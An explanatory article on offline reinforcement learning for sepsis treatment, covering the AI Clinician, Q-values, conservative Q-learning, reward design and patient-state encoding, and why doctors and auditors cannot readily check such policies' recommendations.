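# Why decision policies learned by offline reinforcement learning are hard to interpret and audit in practice

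## How a treatment policy is learned from records, and what a reviewer needs to know about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that produces rules for making a series of decisions, where each decision changes the situation in which the next is made. The program usually learns by trial and error. A chess program, for example, plays against itself and increasingly chooses moves that tend to lead to a win. Offline reinforcement learning replaces trial and error with a fixed record of decisions that people made in the past and what happened afterwards. From this record, the program computes a rule, called a policy, that should do better than those people did. The policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the program can distinguish.

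Medicine is an obvious place to try offline reinforcement learning because hospitals already hold years of electronic charts, and treatment is a sequence of decisions whose results arrive late. But a doctor deciding whether to follow the policy usually gets no reason for its recommendation that anyone could check, and a hospital deciding whether to approve it has no dependable way to test it before use. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from intensive care, especially the treatment of sepsis, which has become a recurring benchmark for the field (Zhao, 2026, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*).

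### Sepsis, fluids and vasopressors

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international treatment guideline, puts the number of cases at about 49 million a year and deaths at 13 million. In many patients, the blood vessels lose their tone, blood pressure falls, and the organs get too little oxygen. Doctors call this circulatory failure septic shock.

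Antibiotics treat the infection. In the meantime, doctors keep up the patient's blood pressure mainly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The fluids, mostly salt solutions, add volume to the circulation. Vasopressors, usually norepinephrine first, tighten the blood vessels. Both treatments can do harm, because excess fluid collects in the lungs and tissues, and too much vasopressor can cut off the blood supply to an organ.

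Nobody knows the best balance between fluids and vasopressors. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock either to early vasopressors with little fluid or to more fluid with later vasopressors. The early-vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid over the first day. By day 90, the median patient in each group had spent 76 days alive and out of hospital. This average result leaves open whether some patients do better with more fluid and others with earlier vasopressors. A learned policy is supposed to exploit any such differences by fitting the dose to each patient and revising it every few hours.

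### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2022) report in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* that later sepsis studies have consistently reused its data and its formulation of the problem.

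The data come from MIMIC-III, a research database from a Boston teaching hospital. The team used 17,083 intensive care admissions of adults with sepsis. For each patient they extracted 48 variables, including age, chronic illnesses, heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory results and the treatments given. The data run from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. The team divided this period into four-hour blocks, giving at most 18 decisions per patient.

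A *state* is the set of numbers that describes a patient to the policy at one moment. Almost no two patients have the same 48 numbers, so the team used a clustering algorithm to sort all the four-hour blocks into 750 groups of similar ones. The policy uses only the group, so any two patients in the same group get the same recommendation.

An *action* is what the policy can choose, here a pair of doses for the next four hours, one of fluid and one of vasopressor. Each drug has five levels: none, and four ranges that each hold a quarter of the non-zero doses in the record. This gives 25 possible actions.

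| Level | Fluid (ml per 4 hours) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute, as norepinephrine) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The *reward* is the number that training is meant to maximise. It is +100 at the end of the sequence if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient died. Earlier steps earn no reward, so restoring a patient's blood pressure or damaging a kidney matters only if it affects survival. Rewards are discounted by 1% per step, so survival ten steps away counts as about +90 now.

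The *behaviour policy* is how the Boston doctors actually decided, written as the probability of each action in each state. If the record held 100 blocks in some state and the doctors gave neither drug in 60 of them, giving neither drug would have a probability of 0.6 in that state. The *target policy* is the proposed new one. To obtain it, the team counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action, then computed which action led to the highest expected total reward. They discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to keep the program from recommending actions that doctors almost never took. The two policies still differ a good deal. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers' reply to critics, reports that the doctors had chosen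 the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and less often than that in the other 237.

The team repeated the whole procedure 500 times with different clusterings, picked the version with the highest statistical lower bound on its performance, and tested it on a second database with 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive care units. That database recorded only deaths in hospital, so the test used those instead of 90-day deaths. On the scale from −100 to +100, the estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to those recommended. The policy generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the test data were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time under the policy.

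No patient had received treatment on the AI Clinician's advice. These figures come from off-policy evaluation, which uses data produced by the behaviour policy to estimate how well a target policy would do. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the system, described it as a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" as a medical device.

### Why the system cannot learn on patients

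A chess program may lose a million games before it plays well. Learning the same way in intensive care would mean giving a patient a dose that nobody has reason to think right, to see what happens. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) call that approach patently unethical in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, the critique that prompted the developers' reply.

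Hospitals do experiment on patients, but with safeguards that an exploring program would lack. In the trial by Peake and colleagues, the organisers chose two strategies, neither clearly favoured by the medical evidence. Ethics boards approved the protocol, an independent committee examined the results from the first 500 patients, and doctors could give fluids and vasopressors together to any patient whose blood pressure became critical. Enrolment took from October 2021 to November 2025, even though the trial compared only two strategies. The AI Clinician chooses among 25 actions at up to 18 points in a patient's stay. No trial could test all the possible sequences, and most would be impossible to justify trying.

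So the program has to learn from the charts, and it can't use information they don't contain. When a chess program learns something wrong, it soon loses games, which helps correct the error, but a policy that learns something wrong from old charts gets no such correction before someone uses it.

### What the doctor asks and what the auditor asks

A doctor using a learned treatment policy needs to know why the recommended dose is right for a particular patient at that moment. An auditor, who may work for a hospital, a regulator or an insurer, has to judge whether the policy is acceptable for all the patients it may be used to treat.

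*Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) makes much the same distinction, using the AI Clinician as its example, and places moral accountability on the doctor's side. Philosophers commonly hold that people are responsible for a decision only if they have enough control over it and understand it well enough. A doctor who follows the AI Clinician makes the final decision, but has no control over how the program interpreted the data and cannot tell how it reached its dose. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has lost fluid in ways that no electronic chart records. Because these losses are missing from the data, the program may recommend more fluid even though anyone at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

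They place safety assurance on the auditor's side. The developer of a safety-critical product writes a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This is manageable for a pacemaker, whose software has a narrow and predictable job, but much harder when even the developers can't fully specify what the software should do.

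Habli and colleagues see a dilemma in treating the doctor's power to overrule the program as a substitute for a safety case. If doctors form their own view of every case before looking at the recommendation, the program adds little, but if they don't, they are accepting it blindly and their final say doesn't protect patients. The dilemma is perhaps less strict than it sounds, because a doctor who could quickly check the reason for a recommendation would not need to redo the whole decision. It therefore matters what a checkable reason would consist of.

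### What a checkable reason looks like

In medicine such a reason usually has three parts: a finding, a mechanism or guideline that links the finding to the treatment, and an expected effect that someone can observe. For example, a patient in septic shock has already had 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight, but their mean arterial pressure is still only 55 mm Hg. The doctor raises the patient's legs, which sends blood back towards the heart, imitating a dose of fluid. The heart pumps no more per beat, so further fluid is unlikely to help. The doctor starts norepinephrine and expects the pressure to reach about 65 within minutes.

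A colleague can challenge all of this. A nurse can repeat the measurement, and the guideline is public. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) advise giving fluid first and a vasopressor if low pressure persists, set an initial target of 65 mm Hg, and favour tests such as the leg raise for guiding fluids. Vasopressors act almost at once, so everyone present will soon know whether the pressure rose.

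A reason that can be checked may still be wrong. The guideline panel rated the evidence for giving fluid before vasopressors as very low in certainty, but Prescott and colleagues also explain the reasoning behind the advice. Early vasopressors might help patients whose organs are in immediate danger, but they would also expose some patients to an unnecessary drug when fluid alone would soon have corrected their blood pressure. A doctor who disagrees with the advice can dispute that reasoning directly.

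The AI Clinician recommends a pair of doses without predicting a short-term effect that a doctor could check. It aims to improve the patient's chance of being alive in 90 days, and nobody can observe how a single four-hour dose changes that chance. Its developers, Komorowski and colleagues, defended this choice in their 2019 reply. They cite trials of treatment aimed at blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels as evidence that improving such short-term measures can worsen long-term survival, and add that experienced doctors warn their juniors against "making the numbers look good". If they are right, a doctor who insists on a visible short-term effect may reject doses that would have saved lives. But if a policy's benefit comes from disregarding short-term measures, the doctor cannot use those measures to judge whether a particular dose was a good one.

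### Readable policies, added explanations and audits

One remedy is to use an *interpretable policy*, which a domain expert can read and follow without a separate explanation. A short decision tree would qualify. For example, when mean arterial pressure is below 65, the tree might prescribe fluid if the patient has had less than 30 ml per kilogram and a vasopressor otherwise. Anyone reading the tree can see exactly what determined the dose. The AI Clinician's policy, by contrast, is a list of 750 group numbers with a pair of doses beside each. A doctor would learn nothing from the entry for group 517 without knowing what sort of patient belongs to that group.

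The other remedy leaves the policy unchanged and adds a *post-hoc explanation*, in which a separate method accounts for the policy's output after training. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues did this by training a second model, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote), to predict from the patient's data whether the AI Clinician would give a drug at all. They then ranked the variables by how much the predictions relied on them. Sensible clinical measurements dominated the ranking, and the team concluded that the recommendations were clinically interpretable. Jeter and colleagues objected that a ranking over all patients and all time points does not explain any single dose. The developers replied that the ranking described the policy as a whole, and conceded the point about individual patients. The ranking might therefore interest an auditor, but it could not tell a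 doctor why the AI Clinician recommended a particular dose.

An explanation can also be about the individual patient and still be false. A *faithful explanation* describes what determined the output. Suppose a screen shows a vasopressor dose with the words "because of low blood pressure". One way to test this is to run the policy again with normal blood pressure and everything else unchanged. If the dose drops to zero, the explanation has passed a test of faithfulness. If the dose stays the same, the explanation was only plausible. It may still persuade a doctor because it is what they would expect to read, but Zhao warns that such plausibility is not evidence of faithfulness.

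An *audit* is a systematic check, by someone other than the developer, of whether a policy is acceptable to use. A hospital might run the policy over its own charts from the past year and have senior doctors review every case where the recommended dose differed sharply from the one the patient received. The AI Clinician has had outside scrutiny, but under poor conditions. Jeter and colleagues asked for the code in October 2018. By their account, they still didn't have it months later, so they built their own version from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment through hours of dangerously low blood pressure. The developers, who say they put their code online in January 2019, replied that nobody can judge their model from a different one built on different patients, and that one hand-picked patient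 proves little. They were right on the narrow point, because an auditor who has to rebuild a policy is testing the rebuilt version rather than the original.

### Why a diagnosis is easier to check

Most medical AI in use so far predicts or diagnoses. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as addressing "what will happen", and reinforcement learning as addressing "what should be done". The difference matters to a reviewer because a diagnosis has a right answer that may become known later.

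A model that predicts whether a feverish patient has bacteria in the blood can be checked against the blood culture result in the patient's chart. This check is imperfect. According to Prescott and colleagues, only about 10–20% of patients with sepsis have a positive blood culture, although doctors identify the responsible organism by some method in 60–70%. Still, the correct answer is eventually known for many patients, so a reviewer can count how often the model was wrong and may come to trust it to some degree, even if nobody understands how it works.

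Suppose a policy recommended a low dose of vasopressor, but the doctor gave a litre of fluid instead and the patient died. Neither the chart nor any later test can establish whether the patient would have lived on the vasopressor. If the doctor had followed the recommendation and the patient had survived, that would not show that the vasopressor saved the patient, who might have survived without it. Once the doctor's treatment departs from the recommended one, the rest of the chart describes a patient whose condition might have been quite different under the policy, and this difference can grow with every step.

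A randomised trial can compare treatments by giving them to groups of patients who are alike on average, but it doesn't show what would have happened to any one patient under the other treatment. Without a trial, treatment effects have to be estimated from the charts, under assumptions about why the doctors chose as they did. A reviewer who can't get a reason for a model's diagnosis can still use the model's score. For a treatment policy that has never been in a trial, the score, such as the AI Clinician's 84.5, is itself an estimate of what would have happened if doctors had followed the policy.

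## How a recommendation is computed, and why the computation is not a clinical reason

A learned treatment policy recommends the action with the highest *Q-value* among those available in the patient's current state. An action's Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. The AI Clinician compares up to 25 Q-values, one for each pair of fluid and vasopressor doses.

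### The Bellman equation

The Q-values come from the Bellman equation. In words, an action is worth the reward it brings immediately, plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over all the states that might come next. In symbols:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, r(s, a) is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor, which is 0.99 for the AI Clinician. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the patient will be in state s′ at the next step. The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′.

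Q appears on both sides because the value of a dose now depends on the values of the doses four hours later, which depend on the values of the doses four hours after that. The program starts with arbitrary values and applies the equation repeatedly until they stop changing. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that this always leads to the same solution if the states and actions form a finite table, as they do in their policy, which has 200 states and 30 actions.

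Suppose a patient can have either fluids or a vasopressor. After fluids, the patient moves to state A or state B with a probability of 0.5 each. After a vasopressor, the probabilities are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. On the AI Clinician's scale, where certain survival is +100 and certain death is −100, A has a value of 80 and B has a value of 20. Ignoring the discount, fluids score 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 and the vasopressor scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62, so the policy recommends the vasopressor.

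The developers then add new charts, including those of four patients in state B who received a rare dose. All four survived, so the average outcome of that dose is +100. This makes it the best action in B and raises the value of B from 20 to 100.

| Action now | Chance of A | Chance of B | Score when B is worth 20 | Score when B is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 90 |
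| Vasopressor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 62 | 86 |

The policy now recommends fluids, although nothing about this patient has changed. The recommendation changed because of four other patients, who were in a state this patient may never reach and received a dose that nobody is proposing to give now.

If the Q-values were correct, the treatment with the highest one would have the best expected outcome, which would be an excellent reason to choose it. But a doctor can't check whether 90 is correct. The number is an average over many possible futures, each with its own later treatments, and it doesn't include a clinical finding to measure again or a mechanism to dispute. An engineer with access to a small table could trace the change back to the four patients, but the doctor sees only the recommended dose, which would be the same if the scores were 90 and 10.

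### Why the maximum favours rare doses

The new value of B is probably too high. Suppose the rare dose is no better than the usual treatment in B, where a value of 20 corresponds to 60% survival. All four patients given the dose would still survive 13% of the time by chance. If doctors had tried ten such doses in B on four patients each, the chance that all four patients survived on at least one dose would be about 75%. The maximum in the Bellman equation would then select that dose, and its lucky result would become the value of B.

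Bad luck doesn't balance this out, because if a rare dose scores too low after its patients happened to die, the program passes over it and the error has little effect. Luck affects the scores of common doses much less. In this example, the typical error is about 5 points with 400 patients and 49 points with four. A policy may therefore recommend rare actions where, as Zhao warns, the data support them least.

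The AI Clinician's developers discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which would have excluded the four survivors. This cutoff helps, but five out of five patients would still survive by luck 8% of the time. A table of 750 states and 25 actions has 18,750 state-action pairs where something similar could happen. Each overestimate also spreads, because a higher value for B raises the score of every earlier action that might lead to B.

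The problem gets worse when a neural network replaces the table, as in many later studies. The network uses the patient's measurements to calculate a Q-value for every action, including those that no doctor ever took in a similar patient. A table would have no entry for such an action, but the network extrapolates from other patients and doses. If the resulting Q-value is too high, it can exceed the values of all the other actions and make that action the recommendation.

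In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kumar, Zhou and colleagues measured this effect using recordings of a simulated one-legged robot controlled by a near-expert program. They trained a network with an existing method that restricts the policy to actions resembling those in the data. Throughout training, the network's highest score among several random actions exceeded its score for the near-expert program's actions, and the gap kept growing. Because training never tried those random actions on the robot, it could not correct the error.

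Liu and colleagues tried to show doctors how uncertain each score was. They drew 100 random samples of patients from their data, with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the Q-values for each sample. Their display marked a range of doses that were not clearly worse than the recommended one, as well as doses that never occurred in the data. This is more useful to a doctor than a single dose, but resampling can't reveal luck already in the records. If only four patients received a rare dose and all four survived, any of them drawn in a sample would still be survivors, so the dose would look both excellent and certain.

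### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues proposed lowering the scores of actions that the data don't support. Their method, conservative Q-learning, has become a standard choice in offline reinforcement learning. Ordinary training adjusts the Q-values to reduce the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty, so that training minimises

α · (average Q under m − average Q under b) + ½ · average of (Q − target)²

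The target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The behaviour policy b describes how often doctors chose each action. The comparison distribution m usually gives more weight to actions that currently score well. The first part of the formula lowers scores for actions drawn from m and raises them for actions that doctors took. The constant α sets the strength of this penalty.

For Q-values in a table, Kumar and colleagues derive what each update does to a score:

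Q(s, a) = target − α · (m(a | s) / b(a | s) − 1)

An action's score falls below the target if the action is less common in the records than in the comparison distribution, and rises above the target if it is more common.

In the example where B is worth 20, suppose that doctors gave fluids to 80% of patients in this state and a vasopressor to 20%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that m gives each action a probability of 0.5 and that the values of A and B are unchanged.

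| Action now | Expected benefit | How often doctors chose it | Score with α = 5 | Score with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids | 50 | 80% | 51.9 | 53.8 |
| Vasopressor | 62 | 20% | 54.5 | 47.0 |

The policy recommends the vasopressor when α is 5 and fluids when α is 10, with the switch at 6.4. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives 1 to 10 as a common range for α, although a suitable value depends on the size of the rewards. Some versions adjust α automatically during training.

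Fluids score 53.8 and the vasopressor 47.0 because fluids were the more common choice, even though the vasopressor's estimated benefit is 12 points higher. A doctor who saw only the scores would naturally conclude that fluids offered the better outcome. The recommendation may still be good, since what most doctors do in a given state reflects a lot of experience, and the estimate for the less common treatment rests on fewer patients. But a doctor would check a claim about expected outcomes differently from a claim about usual practice, and the score doesn't show which of the two drove the recommendation.

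Separating them again is hard. The developers could help by displaying how often doctors chose each action. They could also display the target without the current penalty, but in a real policy the target already includes the penalised scores of later states. Removing the penalty everywhere would require retraining the policy without it, which would bring back the overestimates that the penalty was meant to prevent.

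The method mathematically guarantees that, if α is large enough, the average score of the policy's own choices in a state is, with high probability, no higher than their true value. Kumar and colleagues state that this holds for the average and not for each action. A common action can still score too high, as fluids do in the table (53.8 for a benefit of 50), so the guarantee is of little help to a doctor comparing two doses. It also depends on the records being a fair guide to what treatments do. Zhao therefore describes conservatism as evidence about a policy's statistical behaviour, not as a certificate of clinical safety.

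*Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that as α increases, the policy becomes more likely to repeat the actions in the data. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) worry that conservative Q-learning will mostly recommend common treatments even when these are worse. They resampled the training data so that rare treatments appeared more often, and estimated better outcomes for both diabetes and sepsis patients than with conservative Q-learning alone. Their method adds another setting that affects the scores, and a doctor looking at the recommendation can't see this setting or α.

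### What the reward counts as a good outcome

Every Q-value is an estimate of future reward, so its meaning depends on what the developers chose to reward. The AI Clinician's reward depends only on survival, so a full recovery scores the same +100 as survival with permanent kidney failure.

A reward that arrives only at the end is also hard to learn from, because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best care. *medR* (2026), which proposes a different reward, warns that a policy rewarded only according to whether patients survive may learn "superstitious" habits from such cases. In its tests on sepsis and mechanical ventilation, that kind of policy had the lowest estimated return.

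Researchers therefore often add smaller rewards before the final outcome. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) gave +15 if the patient survived, −15 if the patient died, and nothing in between. It estimated that its best policy would lower hospital mortality from 13.9% to 11.2%, but named the scarcity of rewards as a weakness. Later that year, the same group's *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* added rewards based on two measures of how sick the patient was, the SOFA score and lactate. The SOFA score rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24, and lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen.

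| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| SOFA score stays the same, above zero | −0.025 |
| SOFA score rises by one point | −0.125 |
| Lactate rises by 1 mmol per litre | −1.52 |
| Patient survives intensive care | +15 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | −15 |

A fall in either measure raises the reward by the corresponding amount. If lactate is in its usual unit, as the table assumes, a rise of 1 mmol per litre lowers the reward as much as a rise of 12 points in the SOFA score, which is half the scale. Few intensive care doctors would agree that those two changes are equally serious. The team says it tried several values and wanted the intermediate rewards to stay small compared with the final one. This is a sensible reason for limiting their size, but it doesn't justify the weight given to lactate relative to organ failure.

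In pain treatment, two policies learned from the same data can differ widely depending on what they are rewarded for. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, trained two policies on records of the same 47,144 intensive care stays. One policy was rewarded only for reducing pain, and the other for reducing both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Patients whose doctors had acted more like the pain-only policy were slightly more likely to die (a correlation of 0.12), while those whose doctors had acted more like the combined policy were less likely to die (−0.32). The policies differed mainly in what they recommended for patients with many other illnesses. These correlations don't show that either policy would change the number of deaths.

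In the combined reward, a death counts ten times as much as maximum pain throughout the stay. If we ignore the discount, the policy would trade a rise of five percentage points in the risk of death for a reduction in average pain of half the scale. Some patients might accept that trade and others would be horrified. According to the paper, the researchers tested different weights and chose the final settings by how well the networks fitted held-out data. Those settings apparently included this weight, so the researchers seem to have used a technical criterion to make an ethical choice.

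Discounting involves a similar choice. Romero-Hernández and Camara discount rewards by 1% per step, like the AI Clinician's developers, but their steps last one hour instead of four. The penalty for a death five days from now therefore has about 30% of its full weight in today's decision, compared with about 74% if the steps lasted four hours.

Changing only the reward also changes sepsis recommendations. Liu and colleagues first rewarded survival to discharge alone, then added a reward whenever a patient's predicted risk of death fell. The average recommended fluid dose dropped from 485 to 419 ml per four hours. The share of doctors' actions that the method classified as clearly worse than its own recommendation fell from 69.9% to 64.0%. A doctor's dose could therefore stop being classified as clearly worse because the developers chose a different reward before training.

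*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison of four rewards, using conservative Q-learning with the same settings on 25,370 intensive care stays. Three of the rewards were familiar ones based on survival alone, survival with SOFA and lactate, and survival with a score based on vital signs. For the fourth, a language model read each patient's discharge summary and rated the course of the illness from 1 to 5, and a second model learned a reward from these ratings.

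Patients treated closer to the recommended doses had lower mortality, and this association was nearly equally strong for the summary-based, survival-only and SOFA-lactate policies. The summary-based policy was more strongly associated with faster recovery and lower doses. Mortality therefore gave little basis for choosing among the policies, and the choice depended on how much weight to give recovery time and the burden of treatment.

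Using a language model doesn't remove the value judgements either. Tan and colleagues wrote a scale that gives a 1 to a rapid death that better treatment might have prevented and a 2 to a slow death after prolonged organ failure. Someone who dreads a long death on machines might reverse that order. The model's ratings agreed with those of three doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other, but they all applied the same scale, so their agreement doesn't test whether the scale is right.

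Zhao argues that researchers should treat sensitivity to the reward as a main result. If small changes to the reward produce very different policies, the study has found a problem with its definition of success and has not identified the best treatment. Zhao also advises against expressing absolute prohibitions as large negative rewards, because the program can still break a prohibition if doing so earns enough reward elsewhere. A doctor reading a recommended dose sees none of this. To question the value judgements behind the dose, they would need to see the reward formula and know how the advice changes under other reasonable formulas.

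### Less vasopressor for the sickest patients

The second policy by Raghu and colleagues is well known for a recommendation that nobody could properly explain. They trained it on data from 17,898 sepsis patients. Its neural network took 48 measurements and gave Q-values for the same 25 types of action as the AI Clinician. For patients with SOFA scores up to 15, the policy used vasopressors sparingly, much as the doctors did. Above 15, where patients have several failing organs, the doctors used far more vasopressor but the policy did not.

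Raghu and colleagues thought it more likely that there were too few such patients to learn from than that the policy had found something the doctors had missed. They suggested that doctors might not want to rely on the policy for these patients. Their mortality comparison was consistent with this. Among moderately ill patients, deaths were lowest when the doctor's dose matched the recommendation, but this was not true of the sickest group.

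Bias could also explain the recommendation. Doctors give the most vasopressor to the patients who are closest to death, so high doses appear in the records alongside high mortality. If the measurements don't fully capture how sick those patients were, the program may wrongly attribute their deaths to the drug. Liu and colleagues found this kind of bias against intensive treatment in their own work.

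The Q-values can't show which explanation is right, because all of them would produce the same low score for a high dose. The network calculated separate values for the patient's condition and for what each action added, but this split doesn't give a reason for either value. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) still uses this policy as its example of why opaque treatment advice would be unacceptable in practice. The policy is an early system, and newer methods would penalise unusual doses. For the sickest patients, such a penalty would probably bring the policy closer to the doctors' decisions, but only by making it copy them more, which would leave the original disagreement unexplained.

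### Different advice from the same data

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) examined how much a policy of this kind depends on design choices that could reasonably have been different. They trained similar networks on data from 7,956 sepsis patients, changing one part of the design at a time. Since they couldn't know which policy was best, they compared how often each one recommended each of the 25 actions.

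Lu and colleagues trained the same neural network five times on the same data, changing only the seed, a value that determines the random numbers used to start training. The seed should hardly matter, but the resulting policies differed considerably in how often they recommended vasopressors. A doctor might therefore see a different dose for the same patient depending on the seed. The policies had similar estimated values, which gave no good reason to prefer one to another. The researchers followed a common practice and kept the run with the highest estimate for their other comparisons, but with estimates this close, noise could easily have determined which run that was.

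The recommendations depended on the reward too. The original version rewarded hourly improvements in a patient's predicted chance of surviving 30 days. When Lu and colleagues replaced this with rewards based on long-term survival and organ failure at the end of the stay, the policies recommended high fluid doses more often, and in one version they recommended the maximum dose 40% of the time. These policies also varied more between seeds, which is a problem for anyone who considers long-term survival the more meaningful goal.

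Other design choices, including the length of the time steps and the type of network used to summarise the patient's history, also had large effects. Lu and colleagues compared two common types of network that perform about equally well on many tasks. They found that one led to noticeably more treatment with fluids than the other, and they could think of no medical or statistical reason to prefer either. They concluded that earlier researchers could have made slightly different choices and obtained very different policies that also seemed better than the doctors.

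This study is also several years old and didn't use conservative Q-learning. The newer comparison by Tan and colleagues did, and the reward still made a difference. Most of the evidence on seeds comes from outside medicine. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained five leading algorithms on six simulated robot tasks and changed only the seed. The results varied so much that comparisons between algorithms were unreliable. A later analysis of Atari games found that when there was no real improvement, comparing average scores from five runs per game could still suggest one more than half the time. Those researchers could run each finished program to see how well it played, but a hospital has no safe equivalent for testing five versions of a sepsis policy.

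A hospital could still ask the developers to train the policy many times, with different seeds and reasonable alternative rewards, and to show where the recommendations agree. Lu and colleagues similarly suggest looking for specific situations in which policies trained in many different ways give the same advice, then having medical experts examine that advice and epidemiologists estimate its effect with more stable methods. Disagreement between versions would be a useful warning to the doctor that a particular dose depends on arbitrary choices.

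Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the versions learn from the same charts and can share a mistake. Lu and colleagues compared patients with different SOFA scores and found that their policies recommended vasopressors for the least sick patients five to seven times as often as doctors gave them. For the sickest, the policies rarely recommended the high doses of fluid and vasopressor that doctors commonly gave. Raghu and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern in severely ill patients, using a different reward and network. Lu and colleagues called withholding high doses from the sickest patients clearly harmful. They suspected that both sets of policies had failed to account for how ill those patients were, and did not take the agreement as confirmation that doctors were overtreating them.

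## What the policy's picture of the patient leaves out or distorts

A Q-value belongs to a state, so a recommendation depends on how the developers turned the patient's chart into that state. They choose variables, fill in missing values, average over fixed periods, and then sort or encode the result. A program can use this state, but a doctor reading it might not recognise the patient.

### From the chart to the state

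In an invented example, a 70-year-old woman has pneumonia and septic shock. Her lactate is 4 mmol per litre at 6 a.m., and her mean arterial pressure is 75 mm Hg at 8. At 10, her pressure drops to 50 and the skin over her knees turns cold and mottled, so the doctor starts norepinephrine. By 10:30 her pressure has risen to 70, and it stays there until noon.

The developers first select variables. The AI Clinician uses 48, and *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses 38. Such lists cover vital signs, laboratory results, treatments and background facts such as age. The mottled knees are lost at this point because they are, at best, in a nurse's free-text note. Even a drug dose can be hard to extract. Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions in the second database, on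 which they tested the AI Clinician. They also had to leave out many hospitals that had not recorded the changing rates of their infusion pumps.

The patient's record also has gaps, because nobody measures everything every hour. Liu and colleagues filled them with the last known value, or with the population average if the patient had no earlier value. The woman's lactate therefore stays at 4 until someone measures it again, even if it has halved. In the data, a six-hour-old result looks the same as a fresh one, and a population average looks like a measurement. A doctor would treat these differently, and might also take a missing test as a sign that colleagues weren't worried. The AI Clinician's data also included some laboratory results that the doctors did not yet have when they chose the dose.

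The developers then summarise each variable over a fixed window, which in sepsis studies usually lasts four hours. The woman's average pressure from 8 to noon is 70, above the target of 65, so the summary no longer shows the half hour at 50. Her treatment is recorded only as the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in the window, so half a litre of fluid given over 15 minutes counts the same as half a litre given over four hours. The summary contains a normal pressure and a vasopressor, and a policy could learn from it that patients with normal pressure should get vasopressors. Jeter and colleagues described this sort of case in their critique of the AI Clinician.

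If the policy uses a table, a clustering algorithm now assigns the window to a group. A patient whose blood pressure is rising and another whose blood pressure is falling can end up in the same group if their averages match. Liu and colleagues added the previous 12 hours of treatment to the state, because two patients with identical measurements may be in very different condition if only one is on a vasopressor. Ordinary clustering still put patients with and without septic shock into the same states. In the 15 states where shock was most common, doctors typically gave very different vasopressor doses to these two kinds of patient, so they were using information that the state didn't contain.

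Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by reweighting the variables before clustering, so that they correlated as strongly as possible with the treatments given, the diagnosis and death. Doses within each state became much more alike. Some of this improvement was built in, because the doctors' doses helped set the weights. The method also describes each patient by five blended scores, which a doctor can't measure at the bedside.

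Many newer policies replace the groups with a neural network. Sun and Tang's network converts the patient's history into 128 numbers. It was trained to reproduce the current measurements and predict the next ones. Unlike a single four-hour average, these numbers can reflect a trend, such as a pressure that has been falling since midnight. But nobody assigned a clinical meaning to any of them. If the 83rd number rises from 0.2 to 0.6, a doctor can't tell whether the patient is better or worse. With 750 groups, a reviewer can at least pull the charts of the patients in group 517 and see what they have in common.

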